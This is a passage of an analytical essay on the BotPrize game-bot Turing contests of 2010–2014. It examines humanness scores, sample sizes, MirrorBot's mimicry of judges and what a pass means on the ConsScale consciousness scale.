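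### The built-in bot in 2010

The 2010 contest had three one-hour sessions of four matches each. Five competing bots took part, along with six or seven judges and one or two copies of the bot that comes with the game. The results in the table are from *Botprize 2010*, a set of slides by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, the team behind UT^2.

| Player | Humanness |
|---|---|
| Seven human entries | 35.48% to 80.00% |
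| The game's built-in bot | 35.40% |
| CC-Bot2 | 31.82% |
| UT^2 | 27.27% |
| ICE-2010 | 23.33% |
| Discordia | 17.78% |
| w00t | 9.30% |

The game's built-in bot scored higher than CC-Bot2, but it was not a competitor, so CC-Bot2 won. Arrabales and Muñoz don't mention the built-in bot's higher score. They compared CC-Bot2 with the least human-like person, who scored about 35%, and concluded that it had narrowed the gap with human players. The built-in bot, which comes with the game, had narrowed that gap further.

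The slides are the only source for the built-in bot's score. The results table in *UT^2* omits it, and a later commentary, Conscious Entities' *The bots are back in town* (2014), is slightly at odds with it, describing the built-in bots as fairly good imitators of humans but generally less convincing than the contestants. Still, the score looks like it came from a real count of verdicts, because 40 "human" verdicts out of 113 would give exactly the 35.3982% on the slides.

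If the figure is right, an ordinary game program did at least as well as CC-Bot2, which undermines the main claim about CC-Bot2's architecture. Arrabales and Muñoz wrote that the main difference between CC-Bot2 and the other entries was a mechanism inspired by consciousness, which selects what the bot should attend to. The win would no longer be evidence that this mechanism helped, though CC-Bot2 might have scored even lower without it.

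The samples are also small. Human players judged CC-Bot2 44 times and called it human 14 times. By the usual statistical estimate, its underlying rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%, a range that includes the rates of both UT^2 and the built-in bot. UT^2 was called human in 9 of 33 judgments and would have placed first with 11.

Another explanation for CC-Bot2's lead, unrelated to attention, is that it never used the judging gun. The built-in bot didn't use it either, but UT^2 did, and only 46% of its judgments were correct. UT^2's builders concluded that not judging is better for a bot than judging badly. They also suspected that UT^2 had seemed too skilled, and listed problems with sniping, following other players and getting stuck. They called most of these reasons "minutiae", which suggests that small flaws in behaviour can decide the ranking of otherwise capable bots.

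Arrabales and Muñoz could have entered two copies of CC-Bot2, one with the core layer switched off, to find out what the attention mechanism contributed. The architecture allows this, and both copies would have had the same aim, movement and policy on judging.

The judges were not very reliable either. The best was right in 79% of judgements and the worst in 55%, barely better than chance. Five of the seven human entries scored below 50% humanness, so they would have failed the test set for the bots.

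### The winners of 2012

Two bots passed the 50% mark in 2012. Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, in *BotPrize 2012 Champion*, report 52.2% for MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu, and 51.9% for a new version of their own bot, UT^2. The next bot scored 36.0%. Human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*.

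MirrorBot's most distinctive method was to copy the people it met. Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva explain in *Optimising Humanness* that it treated a player who did not attack it as a likely human judge. It then recorded that player's movement, aim, jumps, crouching, shots and choice of weapon, and played them back after a short delay (115 milliseconds in the version they examined), while facing the player and keeping its distance. A judge who stopped to study MirrorBot would therefore see a copy of their own human behaviour. At other times the bot moved around the map and fought by more conventional means, with some deliberate noise in its path.

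The new UT^2 kept its evolved neural networks and its recordings of human movement, but used the recordings to explore the map as well as to get unstuck. Its builders made it less accurate when it moved fast or shot from far away, because evolution would otherwise have given it inhumanly perfect aim. It also pretended to take part in the judging. Jacob Schrum, one of its programmers, explained that people with a grudge will chase an enemy even against their own interests, and that a bot can mimic this.

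The published descriptions of the two winners mention no model of consciousness, but another entrant, NeuroBot, had one. In *A Neuronal Global Workspace for Human-like Control of a Computer Game Character*, Fountas, Gamez and Fidjeland describe its global workspace, built from simulated neurons that communicate by brief pulses. NeuroBot came fourth of six in 2012 with a score of 26.1%. Conscious Entities called it ironic that a plausible outline of human-style cognition had lost to recorded human behaviour. One low score is weak evidence against global workspace theory, but the results of NeuroBot and CC-Bot2 give no sign that a workspace makes a bot more convincing.

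The winners' percentages correspond to 12 "human" verdicts out of 23 for MirrorBot and 14 out of 27 for UT^2, so either bot would have fallen below 50% if one of those verdicts had gone the other way. A bot judged human as often as the average human player that year would reach 12 out of 23 about one time in six. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the UT^2 team, said the result was not a fluke, and UT^2 had also won a warm-up contest the month before.

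It is odd for a bot to seem more human than people do. If judges could not tell the two apart, bots and humans should get about the same score, which in 2012 would have been around 40%. Chance could explain the difference. Conscious Entities raises another possibility, that bots win by exaggerating typical human traits. The judges would then be comparing players with their idea of a human, which many real humans don't match.

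MirrorBot won again in 2014 but scored below 50%. Half of that year's score came from people who watched videos of the matches. This may explain the result, since copying presumably works best on the person being copied, but the new judging may also have been harder for every player.

### What a pass is worth on ConsScale

According to a new calculation with the version 2 formula, passing the Turing test would add 0.0015 to a level 3 reference agent's CLS, raising its score only from 2.22 to about 2.26. Passing would add about 22 points to the score of an agent that had already completed level 9.

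The gain would be smaller still for UT^2, which was at level 2 in 2010. If its other skills were the same in 2012, passing would have added about 0.003 points to its version 3 score. An evaluator who required the architectural components for level 10 would not count the pass, because UT^2 had no means of reporting mental states in words.

A defender of ConsScale could see this as a success, because MirrorBot persuaded judges by repeating their own movements, and a scale of cognitive skills should not give that a high score. ConsScale's designers made the same argument about ELIZA's isolated skill at level 9.

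But the formula doesn't distinguish a trick from a real ability. A level 3 agent that could truly describe its mental states in words (CS 10,1) would also rise from 2.22 to 2.26. MirrorBot's kind of success scores low because of the skill's position on the scale, and an agent with most of the lower skills would get substantial credit for the same trick.

A critic could instead conclude that the contest doesn't test what level 10 describes. A silent deathmatch doesn't require advanced language or reports of mental states, and judges can't ask a bot what it remembers, what it knows or why it ran away. Hingston distinguished the BotPrize, which tests whether a bot can appear human, from Turing's test, which Turing proposed as a test of intelligence.

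The human scores strongly support the critic. If an evaluator required the 50% mark for CS 10,2, five of the seven human entries in 2010 would lack the skill, and the cumulative rule would put them no higher than level 9, while two bots with no language would have it. A test that most of the adults fail and MirrorBot passes is a poor test of the adult human level, whatever weight the formula gives it. The builders had already doubted that a game could test levels 9 and 10 satisfactorily, and treating CS 10,2 as untestable there too would have been consistent with that doubt. The contest would still be a useful measure of believability, which is what game designers want from it.

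### Does humanness rise with the level?

The authors' ratings of the three best bots of 2010 provide the only direct comparison between humanness and ConsScale. ICE-2010 had the highest ConsScale score of the three but the lowest humanness. This is very weak evidence against a link, because their ConsScale scores differ by less than a tenth of a point. All three bots were also at level 2, so the comparison can't show whether humanness changes with level.

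Adding the human players doesn't help much. In 2010, people, at level 10, scored higher than the competing bots, at level 2, as the scale's authors would expect. But the people's scores spanned 45 percentage points though they were all at level 10, and the least human-like person scored less than 4 points above CC-Bot2. Humans also differ from bots in many ways that ConsScale doesn't rate, such as how they move a mouse.

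The best hint of a connection comes from comments by judges and confederates after the early contests. They recognised bots by an apparent lack of planning, stubbornness and a tendency to forget about opponents. These faults resemble gaps in skills at levels 4 and 5, such as planning the next few actions, selecting relevant memories and switching between tasks. A bot that acquired such skills might well become more convincing.

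Judges also recognized bots by signs that had little to do with missing skills, such as getting stuck and shooting too accurately. Several programmers responded by making their bots play worse. ICE-2009, which came second in 2009, was programmed to aim badly. A change like this can make a bot seem more human without giving it any new cognitive skill, so its humanness rating could easily rise while its ConsScale level stayed the same.

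The builders already knew how to make bots at different ConsScale levels by switching on components of one architecture. They could have had the same judges rate these bots, with aim, speed and movement kept the same, to see whether humanness rose with each level. That experiment could settle the question better than another contest between unrelated programs. Reliably detecting a rise in humanness from 30% to 40% would take roughly 350 independent judgements of each version, about eight times as many as CC-Bot2 received in 2010.
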